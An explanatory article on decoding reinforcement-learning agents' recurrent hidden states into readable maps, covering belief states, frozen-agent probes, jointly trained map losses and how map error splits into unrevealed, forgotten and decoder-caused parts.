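# Decoding an agent's hidden state into a readable map and training on the map's errors

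## What an agent's memory holds and what a decoded map is

Map decoding is a way of reading the memory of an artificial agent that sees only part of its surroundings. A neural network called a decoder converts the numbers in that memory into a readable description of the world, usually a grid with a value in each cell. A simulator holds the true layout of the world, so the difference between the decoded map and the true layout can be used to train the agent, alongside the reward for its task.

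*Multi-agent Cooperative Games Using Belief Map Assisted Training* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) puts five agents on a 12 by 12 grid to look for a prey. Each agent sees only the 3 by 3 block of cells around it. On every step it moves one cell or stays put, and it can broadcast a message to the others. To a person watching the game, an agent's movements only hint at where its memory places the prey, and the raw memory is a list of 64 unlabeled numbers.

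Luo and colleagues used a decoder to turn those 64 numbers into three grids, one each for the agents' positions, the prey and the area already explored. On the first step, when the agents had only local information, each agent's prey grid put the prey somewhere near that agent. One agent reached the prey on step 2 and sent messages. By step 3, all five agents' prey grids were bright around the correct cell.

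### Reward, partial observability and the hidden state

Reinforcement learning trains an agent through reward, a number that the agent receives after each action. In the search game, an agent gets −0.05 for every step before it reaches the prey and no penalty afterwards, so its total reward is higher the sooner it reaches the prey. A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards, in which later rewards usually count for a little less.

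An agent in the middle of the grid may see nine empty cells, as it would in many other places. Whether it should go east or west depends on which parts of the grid the team has already searched. This is an example of partial observability, which means that the agent's current observation does not reveal everything that matters for its next action. An agent needs a memory to do better than one that maps its latest observation straight to an action, which, as Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) point out in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, has to do the same thing in every location that looks the same.

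A recurrent network gives an agent a memory. At each step it combines its previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$, a vector of fixed length, with the new input $x_t$ (the observation and, in a team, the messages) to produce a new hidden state $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$. The policy then uses $h_t$ to pick an action. Some designs, such as the network of Luo and colleagues, also carry a second vector, but there too the policy reads only $h_t$. In most work on recurrent networks, "hidden state" means the memory, but older statistical work uses the term for the unobserved state of the world. *Predictive-State Decoders* (Venkatraman, Rhinehart and colleagues, 2017) uses "internal state" instead to avoid this confusion.

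### The belief state

There is an exact theory of what an ideal memory would contain. It is the belief state, the probability of each possible state of the world given everything the agent has observed and done. When the agent takes action $a$ and then observes $o$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief state $b$ into a new one, $b'$:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

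$T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ takes the world from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $O(s',a,o)$ is the probability of observing $o$ once the world is in $s'$. The sum uses the old probabilities to predict how likely each state is after the action. Multiplying by $O$ gives more weight to states that fit the new observation, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

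Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a corridor of four cells in which the third is the goal and the other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes in the opposite direction, and a wall at either end stops the agent. The agent starts with equal chances of being in cells 1, 2 and 4, and it moves east. Before it observes anything, the probabilities are 0.067 for cell 1, 0.3 for cell 2, 0.333 for the goal and 0.3 for cell 4. The agent does not see the goal, so the goal's probability drops to zero, and rescaling the rest gives 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second move east, again without sight of the goal, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.164, 0 and 0.736, so the agent is now fairly sure it is at the eastern end, even though every cell it has seen looks the same.

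An agent can act optimally if it remembers only its belief state, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible present states. The expected reward of an action depends on the past only through these probabilities, and the next belief state depends only on the current one, the action and the next observation. An agent therefore has the same prospects after any two histories that lead to the same belief state, and it loses nothing by forgetting which one occurred. Such a summary of the past is called a sufficient statistic.

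An agent's memory needs to hold more than the single most likely state. Kaelbling and colleagues imagine a robot that is almost certain it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. Its best first move may be to look for a sign, but it would have no reason to look if its memory held only the likelier floor.

In a team, a teammate's next move depends on what that teammate has seen, so an agent predicting the future needs joint probabilities over the world and its teammates' histories. Garrido-Merchán (2026) states in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that when several agents act on private information, there is in general no finite sufficient statistic. So in the search game, even a perfect map of the prey's location would leave out some information an agent could use.

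Few agents compute exact belief states, because the update needs correct values for $T$ and $O$ and a sum over all states of the world. Five agents and one prey on 144 cells can be arranged in $144^6$ ways, about nine trillion. Gupta, Crowe and colleagues (2026) note in *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* that high-profile reinforcement learning projects have mostly left beliefs implicit in a recurrent network's summary of what the agent has observed. This summary, the network's hidden state, may come to approximate all or part of the belief state if that helps the agent earn reward. Nobody specifies in advance what each number in it represents, so reading it takes a decoder.

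### Two uses of a decoder

A decoder is a network $D$ that takes the hidden state $h_t$ as input and outputs a map, $D(h_t)$. Each training example pairs a hidden state with the ground truth, meaning the actual state of the world at that moment, which is normally available only from a simulator. The map loss is the numerical mismatch between the decoded map and the ground-truth map, and training adjusts the decoder to reduce it.

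The ground truth also gives the output its meaning. Kaman (2026), in *When to Communicate*, gave each agent in a similar predator and prey game a small layer that turns the hidden state into eight probabilities, and called the result a belief. Kaman trained that layer only on the game's reward. The eight categories helped decide when two agents differed enough to be worth connecting, but the probabilities are not yet a map, because no category stands for "prey in the north" or anything else a person could name.

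A frozen-agent decoder, also called a probe, is trained after the agent's own training is over. The decoder only reads the agent's hidden state and the agent's weights stay fixed, so even a poor map does not affect how the agent behaves.

A jointly trained decoder learns at the same time as the agent, and its error changes the agent as well. The total loss is a weighted sum,

$$L = L_{\text{reward}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{map}},$$

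where $L_{\text{reward}}$ is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the map. Since the decoded map depends on $h_t$, and $h_t$ depends on the weights of the recurrent network, the training procedure can work out how a small change in those weights would alter the map loss, and it shifts them accordingly. The memory comes under pressure to store whatever the map requires, including things that reward alone might never have made it keep. Any objective that someone adds to the main one in order to shape what a network represents is an auxiliary loss, and the ground truth is in this case privileged information, since the agent has it in training and will not have it in use. Luo and colleagues trained their agents in this way, which they call belief-map assisted training.

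A clear map from a frozen-agent decoder is therefore evidence about what ordinary training put into the memory, while one from a jointly trained decoder shows that the extra training worked but is little evidence about what a reward-only agent (the same design without the map loss) would have stored. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (Nasir, James and colleagues, 2026) used both approaches. It trained grid-world agents to output a short templated text about their position, goal, current subgoal, last action and inventory, then fitted separate probes to frozen copies of agents trained with and without the text task to compare their memories.

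The idea of supervising a memory came out of earlier work on how to define state. Littman, Sutton and Singh (2002), in *Predictive Representations of State*, built on work by Jaeger and by Rivest and Schapire and proposed describing a system's state by a set of predictions about how probable certain observations would be if the agent took certain actions. They proved that the number of predictions need never exceed the number of states in the smallest model that uses a belief state. An agent can check these predictions directly against experience, but it can't observe the world states that a belief state describes. Venkatraman and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive-State Decoders*, applied this idea to recurrent networks. They argued that the task loss shapes the memory only indirectly and rarely measures its quality, so they attached a decoder $F$ to the hidden state and trained it to predict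 features $\phi$ of the next few observations. They added the squared error $R = \sum_t \lVert F(h_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}, x_{t+2}, \dots)\rVert^2$ to the task loss $L$ and trained the network on $L + \lambda R$. In their five simulated locomotion settings, mean returns were between 6 and 15 percent higher than for the same learner without the decoder, though in every domain some values of $\lambda$ did worse than no decoder. Guo, Azar and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Predictive Belief Representations*, then found that memories trained to predict observations also encoded an agent's position in a 3D maze and the uncertainty about it. Nguyen, Daley and colleagues (2020), in *Belief-Grounded Networks for Accelerated Robot Learning under Partial Observability*, trained the decoder to predict the belief state itself instead of future observations. They computed the belief state during training in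 simulation, and the trained policy could run without it.

Predictive-state decoders need no ground truth because they learn to predict future observations, which the agent receives anyway. A map decoder produces output that a person can read, but training it requires ground truth.

### In the memory, extractable, used

Someone who looks at a decoded map of the prey usually wants to know what information the agent is acting on. To learn that from the map, they need to know whether the information is in the memory, whether a decoder can extract it, and whether the policy acts on it. The answers to these three questions can differ for the same agent and the same fact.

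The hidden state contains information about the prey's position if knowing the hidden state changes the probabilities of the prey's possible positions. This definition doesn't depend on any particular decoder. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, 2022) measured this kind of information in recurrent networks learning to estimate future reward. As training went on, the hidden states shared more information with beliefs about variables that mattered for optimal control and less with beliefs about other variables. An agent may therefore observe a fact without retaining it in its hidden state.

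What can be extracted from a hidden state depends on the decoder and how much data it gets. If a decoder succeeds on situations it was not fitted to, either the information is there or the decoder has learned what the world usually looks like, and a proper comparison has to rule out the second possibility. If it fails, the information may be missing or may be in a form that decoder can't read. Information can also be more or less easy to extract, which accuracy alone does not show. Nasir and colleagues therefore refitted their probe on growing portions of the data and each time added its errors on the next portion to a running total. A probe that predicts well after a few examples has a smaller total than one that needs most of the data, even if both end at the same accuracy. By this measure, whether the target was in view became steadily easier to extract from the agents trained on the full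 text task, but not from the reward-only agents.

A decoder can find information in an agent's memory that the policy doesn't use, because the decoder and the policy process the same vector separately. In the agents of Luo and colleagues, a single layer turns the 64 numbers into action probabilities and a different network turns them into maps, and the two need not rely on the same features of the vector. Sometimes the best policy even ignores good information. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, two rescuers must each choose one of two doors, with a victim behind one of them. Each has a private signal that is right 80 percent of the time. They score 10 if both pick the right door, −10 if both pick the wrong one, and −20 if they split up. Following the signals then yields −0.4 on average, while the best joint policy ignores them, always sends both rescuers to the same fixed door and averages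 0. If splitting up scores −2 instead, following the signals yields 5.36 on average. A decoder could read the signal from a rescuer's memory equally well in both versions, but the signal would help predict which door the rescuer takes only in the second.

The same gap appears when the readable belief is the policy's own input. Gupta and colleagues compared ways of compressing a belief into a vector for the policy across eight tasks, and found that a vector from which the belief can be rebuilt accurately may still be a poor input for the policy. They also say the main attraction of explicit beliefs is that, after a failure, investigators can check whether the belief was wrong or the policy made a poor decision with a sound one. That check works in their design because the encoded belief is the policy's only information about the unseen part of the world. A decoded map is usually not an input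 to the policy, so deleting the decoder after training would leave every action unchanged. If a bad move follows a wrong map, the memory may have been wrong, the decoder may have decoded a correct memory incorrectly, or the policy may have been using something else. The direct way to find out is an intervention, which means deliberately changing the hidden state and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes as expected from the decoded map.

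## Checking what an agent already stores without map training

An agent trained on reward alone may already store a readable map in its memory, in which case it may not need a map loss. Researchers can check by freezing the trained agent and fitting a decoder to its memory, which takes far less computing than retraining the agent.

Good performance doesn't show whether an agent stores a map. In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025), recurrent agents at first wandered through random 10 by 10 mazes, but after reaching the goal a few times, they took a nearly optimal route to it. They could have become this fast by encoding how the places in the maze relate to each other or by relying on memorized patterns.

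### Fitting a decoder to a finished agent

Researchers run the agent in many environments and save its hidden state at each step together with the true map. They then train the decoder on some of these environments, using its error to update only the decoder's weights, and test it on the rest.

Holding out single time steps instead of whole environments would make the test too easy. A maze keeps the same walls for a whole episode, and the hidden state usually changes only a little between steps. If steps from one episode ended up in both the fitting and test data, the decoder could recognize the maze and output the walls it had memorized. It would score well even if the hidden state held nothing about walls beyond some feature that identifies the maze.

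The recordings should also come from the agent's normal behaviour. The more often Lambrechts made trained agents take random actions, the less information their hidden states carried about the belief state.

*Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner, 2022) gives a full example of the procedure. The researchers recorded 30,000 walks of 1,000 steps each through randomly generated mazes, with a scripted planner choosing the moves. They trained recurrent networks to predict the first-person images along these walks. They then trained a decoder with four hidden layers to output "wall" or "no wall" for every cell of the maze. They used 29,000 of the walks to train the decoder and the other 1,000 to test it.

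The decoder also received the agent's true position and heading, because the target map used fixed grid coordinates that no agent could work out from first-person images. Without this information, the decoder would have failed however well the agent remembered the maze. Pasukonis and colleagues scored only the second half of each walk, because before that the agent had seen too little of the maze to be expected to map all of it.

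The table gives the percentage of cells that the decoder got right.

| What the decoder had to work with | 9 by 9 maze | 15 by 15 maze |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it outputs the average map) | 80.8 | 78.3 |
| The current image | 84.1 | 78.7 |
| Memory of a simple network trained on prediction | 90.0 | 80.2 |
| Memory of the best network trained on prediction | 94.0 | 80.5 |
| Memory of the simple network, trained on the map error too | 99.7 | 88.5 |

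A constant map is about 80 percent accurate because most cells are the same in nearly every maze, so a decoder can reach that accuracy without any information from the agent. In the small mazes, decoding from the best memory was 13 points more accurate than the constant map, and almost the full layout was readable. In the large mazes, it was only about two points more accurate. The same memory still held some information about where the colored objects were in the large mazes. Locating them from that memory gave a mean squared error of 33.8, compared with 56.2 from the current image and 64.8 from a constant guess.

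The results also depend on the decoder. A linear decoder, which can only take weighted sums of the numbers in the memory, did poorly on the walls, and accuracy rose with each added layer up to four. A very powerful decoder, however, might work out the map by itself from a jumbled record of past images. To check for this, Pasukonis and colleagues fitted the same four-layer decoder to the memory of an untrained network. On that memory, the decoder did only marginally better than the constant map, so most of what it found in the trained memories was there because of training.

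### Blind agents in unfamiliar buildings

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) looked for maps in agents that had learned from reward alone (*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*). Each agent starts at a random place in a simulated copy of a real building and must reach a point given by coordinates, for example 5 meters north and 2 meters west of the start. It can move forward 25 centimeters, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It has no camera or touch sensor. At every step it receives the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading relative to the start, and it earns reward for getting closer to the goal and for stopping within 20 centimeters of it.

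After about two billion steps of training in 483 scanned interiors, the agents reached the goal in 95.1 percent of trips through new buildings. Agents without memory almost never did. The agents with memory mostly followed walls, and they detected a collision when a forward move did not change their position as expected. Using the agent's memory, a linear classifier could tell with 98 percent accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision, and with 96 percent accuracy using only 10 of the memory's 3,072 numbers.

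For the map, Wijmans and colleagues trained a decoder to turn the 3,072 numbers into a grid of 96 by 96 cells, each marked as free floor or not. They trained it on 30 moments from each training trip and tested it on the agent's memory at the end of each of 5,000 trips in unseen buildings. The decoder had to predict only cells within 2.5 meters of somewhere the agent had been. They scored it by intersection over union, the area shared by the decoded and true regions divided by the total area the two cover.

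The average overlap was 32.5 percent, which is still far from an accurate floor plan. A decoder fitted to the memory of an agent with random weights, moved along the same paths, scored 12.5 percent. Both memories received the same positions in the same order, so the difference comes from the agent's training.

Some of that overlap comes from what the decoder learned about buildings. When an agent had walked close to one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, forming a corridor. The agent may never have touched the second wall, but such walls often came in pairs in the buildings used to fit the decoder. Wijmans and colleagues therefore call the agent's memory necessary but not sufficient for the decoded map. The map doesn't show which walls came from the memory and which the decoder filled in.

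They also tested the memory without decoding a map from it. They trained a second blind agent to repeat the first agent's trip, starting with the first agent's final memory. Its routes were 13 percentage points more efficient than those of an agent that started with an empty memory, and memory from an untrained agent gave no such advantage. The second agent skipped detours and sometimes crossed areas the first had never visited. The experiment shows that the memory held useful information about the building, but not how much of it the first agent's own policy used, because the second agent had been trained to use that memory.

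Places that turned out not to lie on the way to the goal were also less likely to stay in the agent's memory. Wijmans and colleagues trained another decoder to recover where the agent had been at earlier steps, and it was less accurate for places on a detour, where the agent had gone out and come back. Of the trips they labeled by hand, 62 percent had at least one detour, and the average detour took 101 steps. Someone who wants a complete map of everything the agent has explored would have to train for it.

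### Memories trained to predict later views

Training an agent to predict can also shape its memory and, like training on reward, doesn't require a true map. In *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL*, Gregor, Rezende and colleagues (2019) trained memories to predict what an agent would see later. They fitted a map decoder at the same time but didn't use its error to train the memory. Their main test used a simulated city, a flat plane with randomly colored boxes as buildings. A script moved the agent between random locations, and training used no reward.

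In Gregor and colleagues' method, a second recurrent network starts from the memory at step $t$ and receives the agent's next $k$ actions but no new images. The model has to predict the image at step $t+k$ from the state this network reaches. They varied the largest $k$ from 1 to 12, and predicting further ahead improved the decoding of both position and layout, up to a certain length.

In theory, predicting one step ahead should be enough. The probability of a whole sequence of future images is a product of one-step predictions, so a memory that always supports perfect one-step prediction contains everything needed to predict further ahead. The trouble is that the last few images $x_{t-\kappa},\dots,x_t$ (along with the actions taken) nearly determine the next one. The older memory $h_{t-\kappa}$ adds almost nothing:

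$$p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{t-\kappa},\dots,x_t,\,h_{t-\kappa}) \approx p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{t-\kappa},\dots,x_t)$$

A change in the older memory then barely changes the prediction error, so training gets almost no signal about what the memory should keep. Twelve steps later, the agent may have turned to face a building it last saw much earlier. Predicting the image at that step requires knowing where the building is.

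The kind of prediction also mattered. With a contrastive loss, the network picks out the correct later moment from a set of alternatives, some from the same walk and some from other walks, instead of producing an image. Of the losses that Gregor and colleagues compared, this one gave the most accurate decoding of the agent's position at every prediction length, but its maps were poor. Their explanation is that telling apart two moments of the same walk requires precise knowledge of position, while two random cities look so different that the network can tell them apart without knowing the layout of either. So being able to decode position, as Guo and colleagues had done, doesn't guarantee that the memory also holds a map.

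The best maps came from a model that generated whole images. In two sets of examples from Gregor and colleagues, the mean squared map error was about 160 for contrastive training with one-step prediction and about 117 for a generative model predicting up to 12 steps ahead, which also produced visibly more detailed maps. The generative model also had a different loss and an extra memory module, so the drop of about 27 percent doesn't measure the benefit of looking further ahead.

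That module keeps a fixed number of entries and merges each new observation into them. Gregor and colleagues also tried a memory that stores a new vector at every step and never deletes any, but the maps decoded from it were clearly worse. Their decoder could look up only a few entries at a time, and they think the information was probably in the memory but hard to extract.

Maps were harder to decode from memory trained on both reward and prediction. In a set of 3D mazes, the map error fluctuated considerably during training. The reward may have been changing what the memory held, or the decoder may have been lagging behind changes in the memory's format. In another test, an agent that collected blocks on a large terrain formed an approximate map, but areas it had not seen for a while slowly faded from the map. The decoder was learning while the agent was still changing, so fitting it after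 the agent finished training might remove some of these problems.

### Foraging agents without a readable position

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained agents to survive in a grid world with food, water and predators. An agent earns reward by keeping its health, food, water and energy above half of their maximum. The arena is 96 by 96 cells, its layout is new in every episode, and the agent sees a block of 9 by 11 cells around itself. Food in one place runs out temporarily, so the agent has to leave and return later. The agent never receives its coordinates, whereas the blind agents of Wijmans and colleagues received theirs at every step.

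The standard version of these agents was trained with an auxiliary loss. A small output layer predicted the agent's position relative to its starting point from the hidden state, and the squared error helped train the memory. This requires path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. A linear decoder fitted to the trained agents could recover their positions from up to 50 to 100 steps in the past or future better than chance. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed the auxiliary loss, the decoder did no better than chance.

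The agents without that loss still foraged. They performed worse in large arenas but not in small ones, and their movement patterns changed little. Simmons-Edler and colleagues attribute the drop in large arenas to the missing position information. This is plausible because in a small arena much of what an agent needs is already in view or close by. But the auxiliary loss could also have helped the network learn in some other way, and removing the loss doesn't show which explanation is right.

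The chance-level result also depends on the decoder, which was linear. Pasukonis and colleagues had found a linear decoder too weak to recover walls that a deeper one could, so the agents may have stored some information about position in a form that a linear decoder can't recover. The data split is unlikely to explain the result. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted the decoder on the first three quarters of each episode and tested it on the last quarter, so the training data included every test arena, which would tend to raise the score.

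Their paper presents the agents as developing memory and planning without an explicit model of the world. That may fairly describe the agents' behavior, but the positions the decoder recovered depended on training the agents to report their position.

### When reward or prediction is enough

Training on reward can lead an agent to store almost the entire belief state if the task requires all of it. In one of the tests by Lambrechts, an agent sees at the start of a 50-cell corridor whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end, and must remember this until it gets there. There are 102 possible states, and identifying one of them takes 6.67 bits of information. The best agents' hidden states carried about 6.5 bits, and no network with less than 5 bits reached the maximum return.

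The blind agents also had a strong need for a map, because they could find walls only by bumping into them and every building was new. When Wijmans and colleagues instead trained agents in a single building with fixed coordinates, the agents learned the shortest paths there and succeeded on every trip, but they failed on every trip in a new building. Their weights already stored the layout of the training building, so they had little need to rebuild it in memory on each trip.

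Sight also reduces the need for a map, because an agent that can see the walls in front of it doesn't have to remember them all. Wijmans and colleagues fitted a decoder to agents with a depth camera. The trained memory did slightly worse than an untrained one on overlap (40.1 against 42.9 percent) but better on accuracy averaged over free and blocked cells (61.8 against 53.1 percent). Agents with vision can still store part of the layout. Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, analyzed 262 trips by a physical robot. They report that the agent's memory held elements of the scene's structure and fairly precise plans over a limited horizon.

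A readable map also may not help the agent with its task. In the 3D mazes of Gregor and colleagues, predicting further ahead improved the maps but did not raise the reward. They point out that the agent could find its goal without a map because permanent landmarks were visible on the horizon.

Reward alone is therefore most likely to produce a readable map when the layout changes between episodes, the agent can't see the whole layout, and the reward depends on remembering it. Training the agent to predict can produce one without reward if the predictions reach far enough ahead for the layout to matter. If a decoder trained on the frozen agent does no better than a constant map, a deeper decoder and one with access to the whole memory are worth trying before changing the agent's training. If those fail too, the information is probably missing, and training the agent on the map's errors may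 add it, as it did in the large mazes of Pasukonis and colleagues.

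## Choosing the map and working out what its error means

A map loss compares the decoded map with a true map, so the designer first has to decide what the true map contains. This decision determines what the memory must hold for the loss to be low. The contents of the true map and the choice of loss together determine what a value of 0.3 in a decoded cell means.

### What the map contains

A map usually has several channels, each a grid for one kind of fact. For search games with obstacles, Luo and colleagues added an obstacle channel to the three for agents, prey and explored cells. A cell can belong to several of these at once, so each channel has its own value for it. The "explored" channel describes the team's past rather than the layout of the world. An agent can fill in the cells it has seen itself, but for the rest it has to rely on messages or guess where its teammates went.

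A channel is most useful when it covers information that helps the agent act but that reward alone doesn't get into the memory. In *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) dropped the grid, partly because they also wanted to train football players, whose positions don't fall on cells. Their decoder predicted each teammate's movement over the next several steps and remaining reward. With both predictions, five agents on a 12 by 12 grid with ten obstacles needed an average of 22.2 steps to finish the search game. They needed 24.5 steps without the reward prediction, 36.9 without the motion prediction and 39.4 without either.

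The reward prediction helped less even though its accuracy correlated more closely with success. Huang and colleagues explain that each agent already had a critic, a network that learns to estimate future reward during ordinary training, so predicting rewards added little new information to the memory. The motion output also included the prey's location, so its larger benefit may not have come only from information about teammates.

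The map can use fixed world coordinates, as in the search game, or keep the agent at its center. Suppose an agent doesn't know which of two cells it is in, but sees the prey one cell to the east. The prey has one definite place on an agent-centered map but two possible places on a world-centered one, so the world-centered map's error includes the agent's uncertainty about its own position. The opposite happens with an exit that is in the same corner of the world in every episode, because its place is uncertain only on the agent-centered map. World coordinates therefore suit agents that know where they are, which is why Pasukonis and colleagues had to give their decoder the agent's position. A drawback of an agent-centered map is that the whole map shifts with each step and rotates with each turn, even if nothing else has moved.

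The map can also show either the present or a later step. If the prey stays put, the two maps are the same. If it moves at random to one of four neighboring cells, an agent that has just seen it can be certain of its position on the present map, but can only assign a probability of 1/4 to each of the four cells on the next one. Training on a map of the next step makes the memory hold information about how things move, such as the direction a teammate was heading. If that map is centered on the agent, it also depends on the agent's next move, so the decoder needs that move as an input.

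### From squared error to a probability

For one cell, let $y$ be 1 if the prey is there and 0 if it isn't. The decoder's only input is the hidden state $h$, so its output $p$ is the same every time the agent is in $h$. Suppose the prey is in the cell 30 percent of those times. An output of 0 has an average squared error of 0.30, an output of 0.5 has 0.25, and an output of 0.3 has 0.21, which is the lowest possible.

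To see why, write $m$ for the average of $y$ given $h$, and split the error $p-y$ into $(p-m)+(m-y)$. Squaring this gives a cross term that averages to zero, because $y$ equals $m$ on average. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p-y)^2 \mid h\big] = (p-m)^2 + m(1-m).$$

The second term is the variance of $y$, which the decoder can't change. The first term is smallest when $p=m$. *Mixture Density Networks* (Bishop, 1994) derives this result for neural networks in general and shows that cross-entropy, the other common loss, leads to the same average. The average of a yes-or-no value is the probability of a yes, so the trained decoder's output is the probability that the prey is in the cell, given the hidden state.

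This is exactly true only with unlimited data and a flexible enough decoder. The probability also applies only to worlds like those in training, where the decoder may have learned patterns such as the parallel walls of the buildings Wijmans and colleagues used.

Small changes to the loss can also mean that the map's values are no longer probabilities. With absolute error instead of squared error, the best output for a cell with a 30 percent chance of prey is 0. Because most cells are empty, a designer may want errors on occupied cells to count for more. If they count ten times as much, the best output for a cell with a true probability of 0.25 is about 0.77. The map still ranks the cells correctly, but its values overstate the chance of prey.

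### The true state or the exact belief

The ground truth and the exact belief state give the same expected loss when used as targets, even though the ground truth puts the prey in one cell when the agent's observations leave four cells equally likely. Nguyen and colleagues used the exact belief state in tasks small enough for them to compute it.

Let $b(s)$ be the exact probability of state $s$ given the history, and $D(s)$ the probability that the decoder assigns to it. If $s$ is the true state, the cross-entropy loss is $-\log D(s)$. After a given history, the true state is $s$ with probability $b(s)$, so the expected loss is

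$$\sum_s b(s)\,\big[-\log D(s)\big] = H(b) + \mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,D).$$

The left side is also the cross-entropy between the exact belief and the decoder's output. On the right, $H(b)$ is the entropy of the belief, which measures its uncertainty and doesn't depend on the decoder. $\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,D)$ measures how far the decoder's output is from the belief, and it is zero only when the two are equal. Training on true states therefore moves the output toward the exact belief without computing it.

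In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) trained networks using the same identity. They drew many small datasets from a random process, hid some of the values in each and trained a network to predict them from the rest. For one family of processes where the exact probabilities are known, the network's predictions were almost indistinguishable from them. The method needs only samples, which a simulator provides for a map decoder as pairs of a history and the true state it ended in.

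However, the true state is a noisier target than the belief. Suppose the belief gives 1/4 to each of four cells and the decoder already outputs that. Training on the belief then gives a zero gradient. If the target is the true state instead, each example pushes the true cell's score up in proportion to 3/4 and each of the other three scores down in proportion to 1/4. These pushes cancel only over many examples.

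Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Why distillation helps*, proved the corresponding result for the loss. The loss measured on a finite sample never has higher variance when the targets are exact probabilities than when they are single outcomes, and the variances are equal only if every possible outcome would have given the same loss. Their proof relies on the fact that averaging over possible outcomes can't increase variance, which also holds for gradients. In the search game, prey that stays put is in the same cell for a whole episode, so the decoder needs many different episodes because extra steps from one episode do little to average out the noise.

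An approximate belief would be less noisy, but its errors would not disappear with more data. Menon and colleagues showed this danger by training a small "student" image classifier on the probabilities produced by "teacher" networks of 8 to 56 layers. Deeper teachers were more accurate, but beyond 14 layers their probabilities became less reliable and their students got worse. A designer can also combine the two kinds of target. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, which minimizes the ordinary loss on the actual outcomes plus a weighted penalty for departing from the teacher's probabilities.

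### An early agent trained on the true state

In *Neural belief states for partially observed domains*, Moreno, Humplik and colleagues (2018) used the true state to train an agent in MiniPacman, a maze of 15 by 19 cells. The agent eats food while ghosts chase it, and it sees only the 5 by 5 cells around itself. A recurrent network summarized the history, and a decoder learned to model the complete state of the maze from that summary. The decoder's error also trained the recurrent network. The decoder produced samples, each a complete maze that might be the true one, instead of giving each cell a separate probability.

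Moreno and colleagues then trained a new decoder on each agent's memory to compare what the memories contained. These decoders predicted the maze much better from the memory trained on true states than from that of an agent without the auxiliary loss. In their examples, the agent trained on true states kept track of the ghosts and the food it had already eaten. The memory of the agent without the loss held rather limited information about what was uncertain.

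Training on true states also improved the reward without changing the agent's architecture. A variant that learned to reconstruct its observations needed no privileged information, but it improved the reward only modestly. Moreno and colleagues regard training on true states as an upper bound on what such unsupervised methods could achieve.

### Three sources of map error

A high map loss can mean that the agent hasn't looked in the right places, that it has forgotten what it saw, or that the decoder reads its memory badly. The expected squared error splits into exactly these parts. For one cell, let $q$ be the probability of prey given the agent's full history, $c$ the probability given only its hidden state, and $p$ the decoder's output. Then

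$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p-y)^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}_{\text{not revealed by the history}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(c-q)^2]}_{\text{lost by the memory}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(p-c)^2]}_{\text{decoder error}}.$$

In *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) prove a general form of this identity. It holds for any two levels of information where one contains the other, and for every proper loss, meaning one whose expected value is lowest when the prediction equals the true probability. Here, the history contains all the information in the hidden state because the network computes the hidden state from the history. *Beyond calibration* (2022) used a similar split for ordinary classifiers.

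Suppose a target is equally likely to be in any of 8 cells. The agent has looked at 4 of them and found them empty. It remembers 2 of these, and it knows that 2 of the other 6 were also empty but has forgotten which. The decoder ignores the memory and assigns probability 1/8 to every cell.

| Probability of the target in each cell | 2 cells seen and remembered | 2 cells seen but forgotten | 4 cells not seen |
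|---|---|---|---|
| Given the full history ($q$) | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Given the memory ($c$) | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Decoder output ($p$) | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

With a perfect memory and a perfect decoder, the error summed over the cells would be $4 \times \tfrac14 \times \tfrac34 = 0.75$. Forgetting adds $2 \times (\tfrac16)^2 + 4 \times (\tfrac14-\tfrac16)^2 = 0.083$. The poor decoder adds $2 \times (\tfrac18)^2 + 6 \times (\tfrac16-\tfrac18)^2 = 0.042$. The total is 0.875.

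Training cannot bring the error for this history below 0.75. Training a decoder on a frozen agent can remove only the 0.042, while joint training can also remove the 0.083 by changing the memory. To reduce the 0.75, the agent needs a different history, such as one in which it has looked at more cells. In a team, the history includes messages, and training can improve those too. Luo and colleagues used the map loss to train the part of the network that combines incoming messages, and credit this loss with helping the agents settle on an effective way to communicate.

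Cross-entropy splits in the same way. If the decoder assigns one probability distribution over all 8 cells, the total loss of 3 bits consists of 2 bits for what the history doesn't reveal, 0.585 for forgetting and 0.415 for the decoder. Most of the loss in this example is unavoidable under either measure, but the avoidable share is a third for cross-entropy and a seventh for squared error. How serious a memory failure looks therefore depends partly on the choice of loss.

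A constant map would also score a total of 0.875 for an agent that had seen nothing, so a map loss no better than a constant map's doesn't prove that the memory is empty. Checking the map's calibration wouldn't reveal the problem either. Cells marked 1/8 here do contain the target one time in eight, so the map is perfectly calibrated even though the agent has forgotten two cells and the decoder has ignored two more.

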